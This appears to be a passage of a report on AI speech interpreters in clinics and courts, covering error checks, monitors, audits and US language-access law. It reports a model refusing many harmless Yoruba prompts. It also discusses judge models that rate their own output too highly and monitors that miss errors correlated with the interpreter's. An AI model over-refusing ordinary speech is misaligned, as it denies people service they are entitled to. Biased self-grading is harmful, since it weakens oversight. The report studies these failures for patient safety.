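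An interpreter with weak guardrails can be more faithful, because it passes on a threat that a stricter one would block. But weak guardrails are a problem when a service also relies on the model to warn a supervisor about threats or talk of suicide. The model might send a warning for an English speaker but not for an Amharic speaker who says the same thing. The service could also check the English translation, but that would only help if the translation kept the threat.

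Guardrails can also block harmless speech in some languages. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Aziz and colleagues tested, refused 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, close to its 43.5% refusal rate for harmful ones. The automatic judge tended to count too many refusals, so some of these may have been replies in which the model failed to understand the question. If an interpreter behaved this way, a Yoruba speaker might have to repeat ordinary sentences while an English speaker talked without interruption.

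The same person may face several of these problems at once. A woman who speaks a regional dialect of a low-resource language might tell an officer, "He'll kill me if I go home." The speech recogniser could get "kill" wrong, or the translation model could replace it with a weaker word. If the officer hears "He'll be angry if I go home", removing the guardrails would not have helped, because the text they checked no longer contained a threat.

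## How can a person who speaks only one of the languages check the exchange?

A person who speaks only one of the languages can catch some interpreting errors, but every check misses some, and most checks work only on translations of their own words. In the fullest comparison so far, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), English speakers judged Spanish translations with four kinds of help. Even with the most effective kind and time to read and think, they approved about three in ten of the flawed translations.

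### What each person can and cannot see

A doctor speaking through an AI interpreter can't judge how her own words were translated, and though she understands the translation of the patient's answer, she can't check it against what he said. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, call the first case outbound translation and the second inbound. They hold the writer responsible for checking outbound text, while the reader of inbound text knows that software translated it and has to allow for mistakes. In a conversation, each person switches roles with every turn.

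The doctor can check the translation of what she says by comparing her words with something in English. She has nothing to compare with the translation of what the patient says, but the patient does, because he knows what he said. A tool that shows checks only on the doctor's screen therefore covers only her side of the conversation.

A listener who can't understand the original tends to judge a translation by how natural it sounds. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies between translated farm machinery manuals, cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) give a dangerous example in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*. An instruction told a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine, which in a hospital means to stop taking it for now, until the patient could speak to the kidney doctor.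 Google Translate's Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it. The Chinese sounds like ordinary medical advice, so a patient would have no reason to question it.

### Translating the rendering back

The most common way for speakers to check how their words were translated is back-translation, in which software translates the result back into their own language. This could have helped the Kansas trooper whose request to search a car was mistranslated as "Can I find the car?"

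A back-translation can also look right when the translation is wrong. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, entered "tit for tat" into Babelfish, a free online translator of the time, and got the meaningless Portuguese phrase "melharuco para o tat". Babelfish had apparently translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" in English. When Somers translated the phrase back, Babelfish reversed both mistakes and returned "tit for tat". An English speaker who knew no Portuguese would have concluded that the translation was fine.

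Translating a sentence back into the original language can also lead a careful user to reject a good translation. Babelfish's Italian for "Select this link to look at our home page" was acceptable apart from a possible error of gender, but it came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." The Italian word *selezioni* can be a polite command to select something or the plural noun "selections", and Babelfish used the wrong meaning when translating back into English.

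Current systems rarely fail this crudely, but they can still introduce a mistake when translating back into the original language. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) used a sentence telling a patient that they were in hospital because they had fainted after a nurse or doctor placed a drip. Google Translate's Chinese version, translated back into English, read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese marks the fainting as having already happened, so the incorrect "lose" was introduced in the translation back into English.

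Researchers disagree about how far to trust these round trips. Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five online translators. On one automatic measure, the round trip's score was unrelated to the score of the translation itself (a correlation of −0.04), and on another the correlation was moderate (0.61). Somers acknowledges that both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, cites new research in which round-trip scores agreed strongly with people's preferences among leading models. The review in *INVAR-Agri* suggests how both findings could be right, since round trips can rank whole systems fairly well and still be a poor guide to any single sentence, which is what a patient about to take a tablet needs to check.

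Most serious errors remain recognisable when a translation is translated back into the original language. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) planted errors in good translations of COVID-19 material in five languages, then used Google Translate to turn them back into English. GPT-4 judged that 83% to 94% of the errors were still recognisable, depending on the language and the kind of error. Omissions in Tagalog were the hardest to see. GPT-4 knew which error to look for, so a busy doctor would probably notice fewer.

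Translating the interpreter's output back into the speaker's language (back-translation) can't reveal some problems. The polite and familiar Spanish words for "you" both become "you" in English, so an English-speaking doctor can't see that the interpreter used the wrong one. A written back-translation also doesn't show whether the synthetic voice sounded kind or impatient.

If the speech recogniser turns a doctor's "fifteen" into "fifty", the back-translation will match the transcript on her screen, so she has to compare the back-translation with what she meant to say.

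### Four kinds of help compared

For their study of shared translations, Ki and colleagues recruited 73 people in the United States who were fluent in English and knew little or no Spanish. They analysed 72 of them, because one failed the attention checks. Each person imagined passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour and judged 20 translated sentences. According to bilingual annotators, ten were safe to share and ten needed a bilingual person's review. Participants first decided without help, then decided again with one of four aids:

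- Error highlights: a quality estimation model coloured the suspicious words in the Spanish text.
- Explanation: the language model Llama 3 70B described the quality of the translation in a few sentences.
- Back-translation: Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- Question table: Llama wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation.

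The question table shows the two answers side by side, with different colours for matching and differing pairs. If the answer is "two tablets" in the original and "ten" in the back-translation, the user can see the changed dose without comparing whole sentences.

| Help | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Flawed translations held back, after | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
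|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Every aid except the highlights clearly improved people's decisions. People given the question table made the most correct decisions, but they had also done best without help. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain, and the difference between the two groups' final results could be chance.

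Ki and colleagues also calculated a score that takes confidence into account, from 1 (unsure) to 5 (sure):

score = average of ±(confidence ÷ 5)

Correct decisions raise the score and wrong ones lower it, with a confident mistake lowering it more than a hesitant one. Back-translation raised the score from 0.19 to 0.39, while highlights raised it only from 0.16 to 0.24.

Highlights did badly largely because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the tool never explained what the marked words meant. Highlights would make more sense for incoming speech, where the listener can read the marked words, but this study did not test that.

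People rated the explanations as just as helpful as back-translation and question tables, and one wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." But explanations led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other aid, followed by highlights. Ki and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on aids that give users a verdict, whereas back-translation and question tables leave users to compare for themselves.

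The detailed counts make the explanations look less dangerous. In 31 of the 48 cases where people abandoned a correct decision after reading an explanation, they raised a false alarm, rejecting a good translation they had first accepted. In the other 17, they shared a flawed translation they had first held back. That second kind of error happened 16 times each with back-translation and highlights, and 12 times with question tables. In a clinic, a false alarm usually means repeating a sentence, but approving a wrong dose can injure someone.

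The study's flawed translations may also have suited some aids better than others. The researchers planted the errors, and six of the ten flawed sentences had a reversed statement or a word with the opposite meaning, which are easy to notice once translated back into English. The study did not test the aids on softened threats or on disclaimers that the interpreter had added.

Question tables are especially bad at catching additions, because the questions come from what the speaker said. In the *AskQE* tests, Ki and colleagues measured how closely the two sets of answers matched, with 1 meaning identical. Reversed meanings scored 0.475 and omissions 0.746. Additions that changed the meaning scored 0.809, almost the same as harmless additions at 0.814. If an interpreter added "Never stop medication without medical advice" to a doctor's sentence, every answer in the table could still match.

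### Why studies of back-translation disagree

Zouhar and colleagues found in 2021 that back-translation made people more confident without clearly improving their messages. In their experiment, 52 English speakers wrote messages for online forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and software translated them into Czech or Estonian. The writers could revise a message until they were satisfied. Back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the translations rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. Overall, confidence was only weakly correlated with translation quality (0.14).

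Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese to read 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese translations, and decide whether to give each translation to a patient. The doctors first did this without help. Then 35 saw back-translations into English, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation model that rated how much of the meaning each translation had kept.

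The labels raised the doctors' average from 11.2 to 19.6 on the same kind of confidence-weighted score, this time apparently out of 100. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could be chance. But doctors with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous translations. For an instruction about two antibiotics, 94% of them decided correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw a label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

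The labels could mislead doctors because the model that produced them was often wrong. It rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original. Doctors with back-translations did worse than the label group on translations that were good enough to use. Some of their success at catching harmful translations may reflect a general suspicion of the software, since a doctor who rejected everything would also catch them all.

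The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Zouhar and colleagues measured whether people wrote better messages, and someone who notices a problem may not know how to fix it. The translations in that study were also mostly good, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, so there was little to improve and some of the extra confidence was justified. The other two studies asked people only to accept or reject a fixed translation, and almost half of the translations were flawed.

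Back-translation helped with bad translations in the doctors' study, but it worked better for good ones in the study of shared translations, where people approved 80.5% of the good translations and held back only 62.2% of the flawed ones. A plausible reason is that people judge the English they get back by how smoothly it reads. In the doctors' study, the Chinese version of one epilepsy instruction was garbled into something like "seizure of seizure", and 97% of the doctors with back-translations decided correctly. In the study of shared translations, the errors planted in the Spanish were in otherwise well-written sentences. If this explanation is right, back-translation will become less useful as interpreters become more fluent, because the remaining errors will come back in good English. Nobody has tested this directly.

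### Asking the other person

People in a conversation can also check with each other what was understood. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States about how they talk to patients across a language barrier. Many used teach-back, a standard technique in which the patient repeats the plan in their own words. A patient who had heard the wrong instruction about the kidney medicine might answer, "So I carry on taking it until I see the kidney doctor," and the doctor could correct this at once.

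Teach-back is a stronger check on outgoing speech than back-translation because a person has to make sense of the rendering first. A machine could translate a nonsensical rendering back into the original sentence perfectly, but a patient would be puzzled by it. The patient's answer also passes through the interpreter, so a new mistake could hide the first one or create a false alarm. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor substitute because a patient can say yes to something the doctor never said. Teach-back also shows speakers what the listener understood, which is the kind of information that made people in the study by Attanasio and colleagues less satisfied with their translations.

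To check the interpretation of what a patient said, the doctor can repeat what she heard and ask him to confirm it. If the tourist with stomach pain hears, "So you take the blood thinner on Mondays?", he can reply that he stopped taking it. The patient makes the judgment because only he knows what he said. This works less well for omissions, because the doctor can't repeat what she never heard. She could ask, "What have I left out?", but the patient would have to notice what was missing from her summary.

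Rephrasing mainly helps with outgoing speech, and the clinicians often replaced medical terms with simple words. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, one person wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation had "Englishman" instead of "English". Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the problem. But rephrasing can also make a translation worse. Another person replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", which changed a correct translation into one suggesting that the card was obsolete. The speaker therefore still needs some way to tell which wording was translated better.

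Clinicians also watched patients' faces and gestures, and compared how long a human interpreter spoke to the patient with how long the interpreter took to translate back to the clinician. These signs can help either speaker. If a patient talks for half a minute and the doctor hears five words, something is probably missing. But a lost "not" hardly changes the length of a sentence, and a patient who has received a believable wrong instruction may look satisfied.

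Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 translated chats between English and Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog, in which people acted out conversations about housing and jobs. Participants rarely believed they had understood something when they hadn't, but they generally lacked useful information for judging the translations. They were typing, so they could reread a strange message.

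### What a live conversation changes

The user studies of back-translation all used written text that stayed on the screen, and checking it took time. In the study of shared translations, the typical participant took 15 minutes for 20 sentences, or about 45 seconds each, including the time to make a first decision without help. In the experiment with online forms, writing and checking a message typically took 49 seconds. At 45 seconds per turn, checking a consultation of 100 turns would add an hour and a quarter.

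People will check only a few sentences, so they need to choose those where a small error could reverse the meaning or cause harm, such as sentences with doses, dates, allergies, agreement to treatment or the word "not". A system that waits for the end of a turn before interpreting could show the speaker a back-translation of these sentences to approve before it speaks. Systems that interpret continuously, such as Google's, have already spoken part of the translation by the end of a turn, so the speaker can only correct it afterwards.

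A back-translation made from the transcript may also miss faults in the audio. If the synthetic voice drops the last words of a sentence, as one developer reported of Google's preview model, the doctor could be reassured by a back-translation that includes words the patient never heard.

A short warning about a possible mistranslation takes less time than comparing two sentences. Li, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication*, found that such warnings made a chat translation system more effective. In speech, a warning would have to interrupt someone or appear on a screen that the doctor may not be watching. Its usefulness also depends on how well the software detects likely mistranslations.

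Of these checks, only calling a human interpreter lets somebody compare both sides directly. It covers both directions, and the interpreter can correct mistakes as well as find them. It can also be slow. A family doctor told Deng and colleagues about waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning for an interpreter of a rare language, then giving up and using Google Translate.

The clinicians in those interviews usually called an interpreter when they needed a patient's consent. They were more willing to use Google Translate for work they considered less risky, such as taking a medical history. That choice is questionable, because a history consists mostly of what the patient says, and the translation of the patient's speech is what the doctor is least able to check.

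## Can a second model or a later audit catch what the speakers miss?

A second model can catch some interpreting errors that neither speaker could notice, but researchers have tested such checks on text and recordings, not in live interpreted conversations. The best results come from written dialogue, where three language models caught 81% to 90% of the errors researchers had planted. On recorded speech, automatic checks agreed with a human reviewer only about half as well as the reviewer agreed with their own earlier reviews. Bilingual reviewers can find more errors by checking recordings afterwards, but that may be too late to prevent harm, such as a patient taking the wrong dose.

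### How a live monitor would work

A monitor is a program that checks each rendering, ideally before the listener hears it. It scores how well the rendering matches the speaker's utterance, which it receives as audio or a transcript. The system plays the rendering if the score is high, prompts the speaker to repeat or rephrase the sentence if the score is doubtful, and calls a human interpreter if the score stays low.

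When the tourist with stomach pain says, "I stopped the blood thinner on Monday," the interpreter might translate this into Spanish as "I take the blood thinner on Mondays." A good monitor would hold back the Spanish and prompt the tourist, in English, to rephrase, and the doctor would notice only a pause.

*Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026), a paper on what machine interpreting could learn from human interpreters, finds that current systems have no principled way to manage errors.

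A second model could check the interpreter's output, but it can hold back a bad translation only if the interpreter waits for the end of the turn. With a continuous system such as Google's, it can only prompt a correction afterward. Checking also takes time, and LingualAI, a medical app from Houston, already needed 9.7 seconds per message.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents a detector that works while someone is still talking. It looks for words that the speech recogniser would probably have written differently with clearer audio. The system then quotes the words on either side of the doubtful stretch and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them.

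The researchers tested the detector on English meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. When they set it so that 70% of its flags were correct, it found between 10% and 49% of the errors, depending on the set of recordings. Asking for repeats cut the recogniser's error rate by up to 24%, which would bring a rate of 25% down to 19%. But the test involved no translation, and it can't show how a patient in pain would react to the interruptions.

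As in the Toronto hospital tests, repeating a sentence does little when the mistake is in the translation. A monitor would then have to ask the speaker to rephrase or call a human.

### Scoring a translation without a correct answer

Nobody has a correct translation to compare with during a live conversation, so a monitor has to rely on quality estimation. Developers train a model on translations that people have scored, and it learns to predict the score from the original and the translation alone. In an example from IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for such models, people gave the German translation of an English recording 71.5 out of 100 because the style was awkward in places. A model trained on such scores may mark down a clumsy but accurate sentence more than a fluent one that gives the wrong day.

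These models are much better at comparing products than at checking sentences. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, entered a model that takes in the audio directly. In the official test, from English into German and Chinese, it scored 96.2% for ranking whole translation systems as people did. For single segments, its agreement with people was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, this is how often it put two translations of the same segment in the right order:

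(1 + 0.29) ÷ 2 ≈ 65%

A hospital could use such a model to help choose an interpreter, but a monitor that is right about two times in three is much less useful for checking the interpretation of a dose a doctor has just stated.

Errors of tone are even harder to catch. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave quality estimation models pairs of translations in which only one fitted the speaker's intonation, emotion or politeness. Models that read a transcript performed at chance. Existing models that received the audio did no better, partly because they made little use of it. A monitor built on such a model could miss an error like the one in the Geneva consultations, where "You don't have hypertension?" was translated as a statement.

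A monitor would be more useful if it could point to the wrong words, because the system could then ask about them. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) asked three volunteers to mark errors in translations of a Czech debate and an English conference talk. They compared these marks with those of XCOMET, a text-based quality estimation model, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also takes in audio. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a checker finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right.

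XCOMET scored 38.7 out of 100 on translations from English into Czech. The Czech volunteer, who marked the same translations again a month later, scored 71.9 against the first attempt. For English into German, the figures were 30.5 and 55.5. XCOMET scored only 1.8 on English into Hebrew because it marked almost no errors. If a monitor flagged almost nothing during a conversation, the speakers couldn't tell whether the translation had few errors or the monitor was missing them.

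About half of the errors came from misheard speech. Qwen was better at finding these and XCOMET was better at finding pure mistranslations, but the differences were only about one or two points. The test also used just two recordings, so it is weak evidence for running both kinds of checker.

The closest medical evidence comes from written reports. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English, and eight radiologists in Heidelberg checked the translations. Most were good or excellent, but one turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, an increased hardening of tissue, into "multiple sclerosis".

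All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports, and 18 of the translations were rated poor or unusable by at least one of them. No automatic method reliably picked out those 18. Given one of them and one of the other 12, the methods picked out the bad one 51% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers counted a translation as bad only if at least two radiologists had rated it poor or unusable, which left eight, two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, reached 79% and 77%. With so few reports, the true figures could be quite different.

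### What model judges catch

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, for example by answering questions about a translation. Haznitrama and Oh scored ten interpreting systems with checklists about meaning, intent and social fit. They also tested how reliable the judges and the usual translation metrics were.

Across all ten systems together, four metrics had correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 with the checklist scores. Within the output of the two strongest interpreters, the correlations were close to zero. The metrics could be used to distinguish terrible translations from decent ones, but strong interpreters produce few terrible ones.

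For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, 10.3% to 12.2% of the renderings in each metric's top quarter passed at most 60% of the checklist questions. In each metric's bottom quarter, 62.0% to 69.6% passed at least 90%. A monitor that stopped the conversation for every rendering in the bottom quarter would therefore mostly interrupt good ones. Not all of the failures in the top quarter would be dangerous, because the checklist also covers manners and its judge was stricter than native speakers.

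Haznitrama and Oh then tested three possible judges. They planted errors in translations, reworded the checklist questions without changing their meaning, and reversed questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 81% | 90% | 81% |
| Answers that changed after rewording | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
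| Accuracy lost when questions were reversed | 6.1 points | 23.7 points | 58.0 points |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6% on the reversed questions, apparently because it tended to answer yes regardless of the question. A company that used it as a monitor and asked "Is this rendering faithful?" could get a yes for a bad translation. If the company had looked only at the planted errors, it would have thought DeepSeek was as good as Gemini.

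Native speakers agreed with Gemini on 75.4% of the answers they checked and with GPT-5.4 on 69.2%, even though GPT-5.4 had caught more of the planted errors. People agreed with each other about as often, on 69% to 77% of answers in the three languages with figures, which means many of the questions were hard to settle. The native speakers knew only the language of the translation, so these agreement rates are weak evidence of whether a judge can spot a fluent translation that changes what the speaker said.

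Every judge did worse on social fit than on meaning. The judges also had help that a live monitor would lack: a checklist written for that scene (partly from later lines) and the listener's reply. A monitor that has to act before the listener hears anything can't wait for the reply, though it could use the reply to recheck the previous turn afterward. If a doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers with a date, something has probably gone wrong.

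Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, designed a judge specifically for simultaneous interpreting. It lists the facts, events and conditions in a speech and checks for each one in the interpreter's version, without penalising faithful shortening. From English into Chinese, it ranked six commercial systems in the same order as professional interpreters did. On individual outputs, however, its correlation with human scores was only about 0.43, no clear improvement on an older quality estimation model. It runs only after the interpreting has finished, and it uses a reference translation to help find the evidence. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro as its language model, though its questions differ from the ones that DeepSeek failed.

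### Why a similar model may miss the same errors

A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, if the speech recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and the monitor uses the same transcript, even a much better model will miss the error. A back-translation would hide it too. The monitor needs the original audio, and preferably a different speech recogniser.

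Models may also rate their own work too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model it tested as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. In translation, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that the bias was stronger in low-resource languages, where each model relies on a narrow set of phrases. Clinics are also least likely to have a bilingual colleague nearby for these languages.

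Other translation studies found less of a problem. In the *M-GATE* benchmark, the preference was small and mostly limited to Google's judge. Haznitrama and Oh found no sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own translations, and it graded them slightly more strictly than one of two outside judges did. But such comparisons can detect only biases that differ between judges, so they would miss a wrong phrase that every judge rates highly.

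There is evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Shared wrong answers were more common among models from the same developer, models with the same underlying design, and more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

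Buying the monitor from a different company should therefore help, but two excellent models may still misread the same idiom in the same way. Neither study tested live interpreting, so it is unknown how often the two models' errors would overlap there. A buyer could measure this by giving both models a set of difficult sentences and counting the interpreter's errors that the monitor misses. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) recommends that such test sets include omissions, additions and ambiguous sentences, and that a checker always compare the translation with the original.

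### What a monitor would miss in 80 turns

Even a fairly good monitor would miss an error in many conversations. Suppose a consultation has 80 turns and the interpreter gets 5% of them seriously wrong, while the monitor catches 80% of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good turns. None of these figures comes from a study of live interpreting.

The interpreter would make four serious errors. The monitor would catch 3.2 of them on average and miss 0.8. It would also raise 3.8 false alarms among the 76 good turns, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If errors are independent, each turn has a 1% chance (5% × 20%) of containing an error that the monitor misses, and the chance of at least one in the conversation is:

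1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

The monitor lowers the chance of missing at least one serious error from 98% to 55%. If it caught only 40% of the errors, that chance would be 91%. To bring it below 5%, the monitor would have to catch almost 99% of them.

A better interpreter makes the conversation safer, but it also makes each alarm less likely to be correct. The right-hand column assumes the same monitor with an interpreter that makes a serious error in only 1% of turns.

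| In 80 turns, on average | 5% seriously wrong | 1% seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Errors missed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one missed error | 55% | 15% |

With the better interpreter, about six alarms in seven would be false, and a busy doctor might start to ignore them. One answer is to interrupt only for doses, allergies, consent and other high-risk matters, and save other doubtful turns for later review.

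Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a strong accent or a noisy room can cause several in one consultation. For the same average number of errors per conversation, fewer conversations would then contain a missed error, but some would contain several. The monitor may also perform worst on the speech of the patients in those conversations.

### Checking recordings afterwards

If a service keeps recordings, someone who knows both languages can later compare what each person said with what the other heard. This can catch softened threats, lost hesitation and a tone of voice that a text-based monitor can't detect.

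The reviewer needs the original audio. A medical note is a poor substitute, because an AI scribe may copy the interpreter's errors into it, as Rabotin found. The interpreter's transcript and spoken output also help, because they show where an error began. Rabotin had only the finished notes, so he couldn't tell whether the note-taking software had misheard the Spanish or had discarded it and used the English.

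Careful checking is slow and not fully consistent. The volunteers who marked errors for Macháček and colleagues spent 388 minutes on 32 minutes of audio, though that time covered two or three translations of each recording and some repeated work. When two of them marked the same material again, their new marks agreed with the old ones 72% and 56% of the time.

Reviewers may agree more when they correct a translation than when they score it. The Heidelberg radiologists hardly agreed on scores out of five (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their corrected texts were very similar. A correction also shows which word was wrong, which hospital staff need to know before they phone a patient about a dose.

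Most services could afford to check only a sample. It should include randomly chosen turns that the monitor approved, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no missed errors. If a reviewer checks 300 random turns and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule of three (3 ÷ 300). For a service that handles 10,000 turns a day, that would mean up to about 100 serious errors a day. The service would also need a separate sample for each language, since good results in Spanish would be weak evidence of accuracy in Somali.

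Sampling can show that a product keeps confusing two drug names, but it will probably miss a single consultation in which a patient got the wrong instructions. It works best alongside reports from staff and patients. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, now collects reports of AI errors from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But people can report only the errors they notice, so a believable mistranslation may never be reported.

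After a later check finds an error, a clinic can call the patient back, correct the record or stop using the product for one language. A court can correct a transcript, as the court in Victoria did. But a later check cannot undo a search or an operation that the person never agreed to.

It helps to decide in advance which findings would stop the service. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes limits that a system must meet however well it performs on average. In a hypothetical example, missing one warning sign could be enough to prevent the use of a voice system for Somali-speaking patients recovering from surgery. Hussein also wants it to be feasible to hand patients over to a human, since an alarm is of little use if no Somali interpreter is available. The proposal is untested, and hospitals have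 few agreed standards to work from. CHCF (2026), a Californian health foundation, reports that the people it interviewed expect confidence in AI language tools to stay low without clearer rules and robust quality benchmarks.

### The privacy cost

A bilingual person who checks a recording for errors also hears about someone's illness, assault or immigration history. The man in Geneva who preferred to describe his prostate trouble through an app might feel differently if a reviewer could listen to the conversation a week later.

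Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. The Heidelberg radiology reports remained under data protection restrictions even after the hospital removed names and dates. Recordings are harder to anonymize than written reports because a voice can identify a speaker by itself, and changing it could remove the fear or hesitation that the reviewer needs to hear.

A service can ask permission to record, but the person may have to rely on the interpreter to understand the request. A form translated in advance by a human would avoid that. People also need to be able to decline recording without losing the interpreter, though the audit would then miss their conversations. If people with the most sensitive stories decline most often, the sample will contain too few of the conversations in which the interpreter is most likely to soften what was said or refuse to translate it.

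Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from a leak, but it also makes interpreting errors harder to prove. A clinic might discover a wrong dose within days, while an asylum seeker may need the recording much later, when a judge asks why her first interview doesn't match her testimony.

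## Who may use an AI interpreter, and who is responsible for its errors?

US hospitals that take federal money must offer patients a qualified interpreter, and the rules don't recognise an AI system as one. Courts mostly have advice rather than binding rules, and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention interpreting. If an AI interpreter makes a harmful mistake, the organisation that chose to use it is the party most likely to be held responsible, though no court appears to have decided such a case. Many policies allow AI for routine matters and require a human for serious ones, but rarely define which conversations are serious.

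### The US health-care rule

Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, programmes that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 extends this ban in health care, and regulations from 2024 specify what it means for patients who speak little English. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) write in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, that Section 1557 covers almost every organisation in the US health system.

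Under the current text of *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge when a patient needs one. eCFR's *Definitions* sets a standard of accuracy and tone close to that of the medical interpreters' code, and also requires proven skill in both spoken languages. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, reports that neither federal nor Californian rules currently accept AI as a stand-alone substitute.

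A separate clause requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the material is complex, technical or non-literal. Most medical consultations would meet at least one of these conditions.

It is less clear whether the clause covers live speech. The regulations define machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. Youdelman and de Kervor read this definition as including speech. A cascade fits it well because it translates a transcript, but a company selling direct speech translation could argue that its product isn't text-based. That argument wouldn't help a hospital much, because the hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter.

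The clause also suits documents better than conversations, because nobody can review a spoken translation before the patient hears it. The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, and its letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), allows some flexibility in emergencies. A paramedic with no other language help might reasonably use machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter isn't binding and comes from the previous administration.

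The interpreter and review requirements were still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* describes those parts as about sex discrimination, not language.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 on helping people with limited English use federal services. The Justice Department then withdrew its 2002 guidance for organisations it funds. Its *Notice of Intent to Issue this Rescission of Guidance* nevertheless states that Title VI still applies to these organisations, and that denying language help can be evidence of discrimination in some circumstances.

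That July, the attorney general went further in a memo, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), which encourages federal agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. The memo also directs them to stop relying on disparate impact under Title VI. Under the disparate impact principle, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

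The US health department removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Ten days earlier, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026) withdrew the department's language guidance for organisations it funds.

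Suppose a clinic's AI interpreter works well in Spanish but badly in Somali, so Somali patients get worse care even though nobody intended it. Before July 2026, the health department could have treated that unequal effect as a possible breach of its Title VI regulations. The patients now have a weaker case under Title VI, but they can still complain under Section 1557 if the clinic never offered them a qualified interpreter, because the duty to offer one doesn't depend on the clinic's motives.

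The *Language Access for All Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, would give federal agencies a year to ensure that people with limited English can meaningfully use their services.

### Advice and proposals for courts

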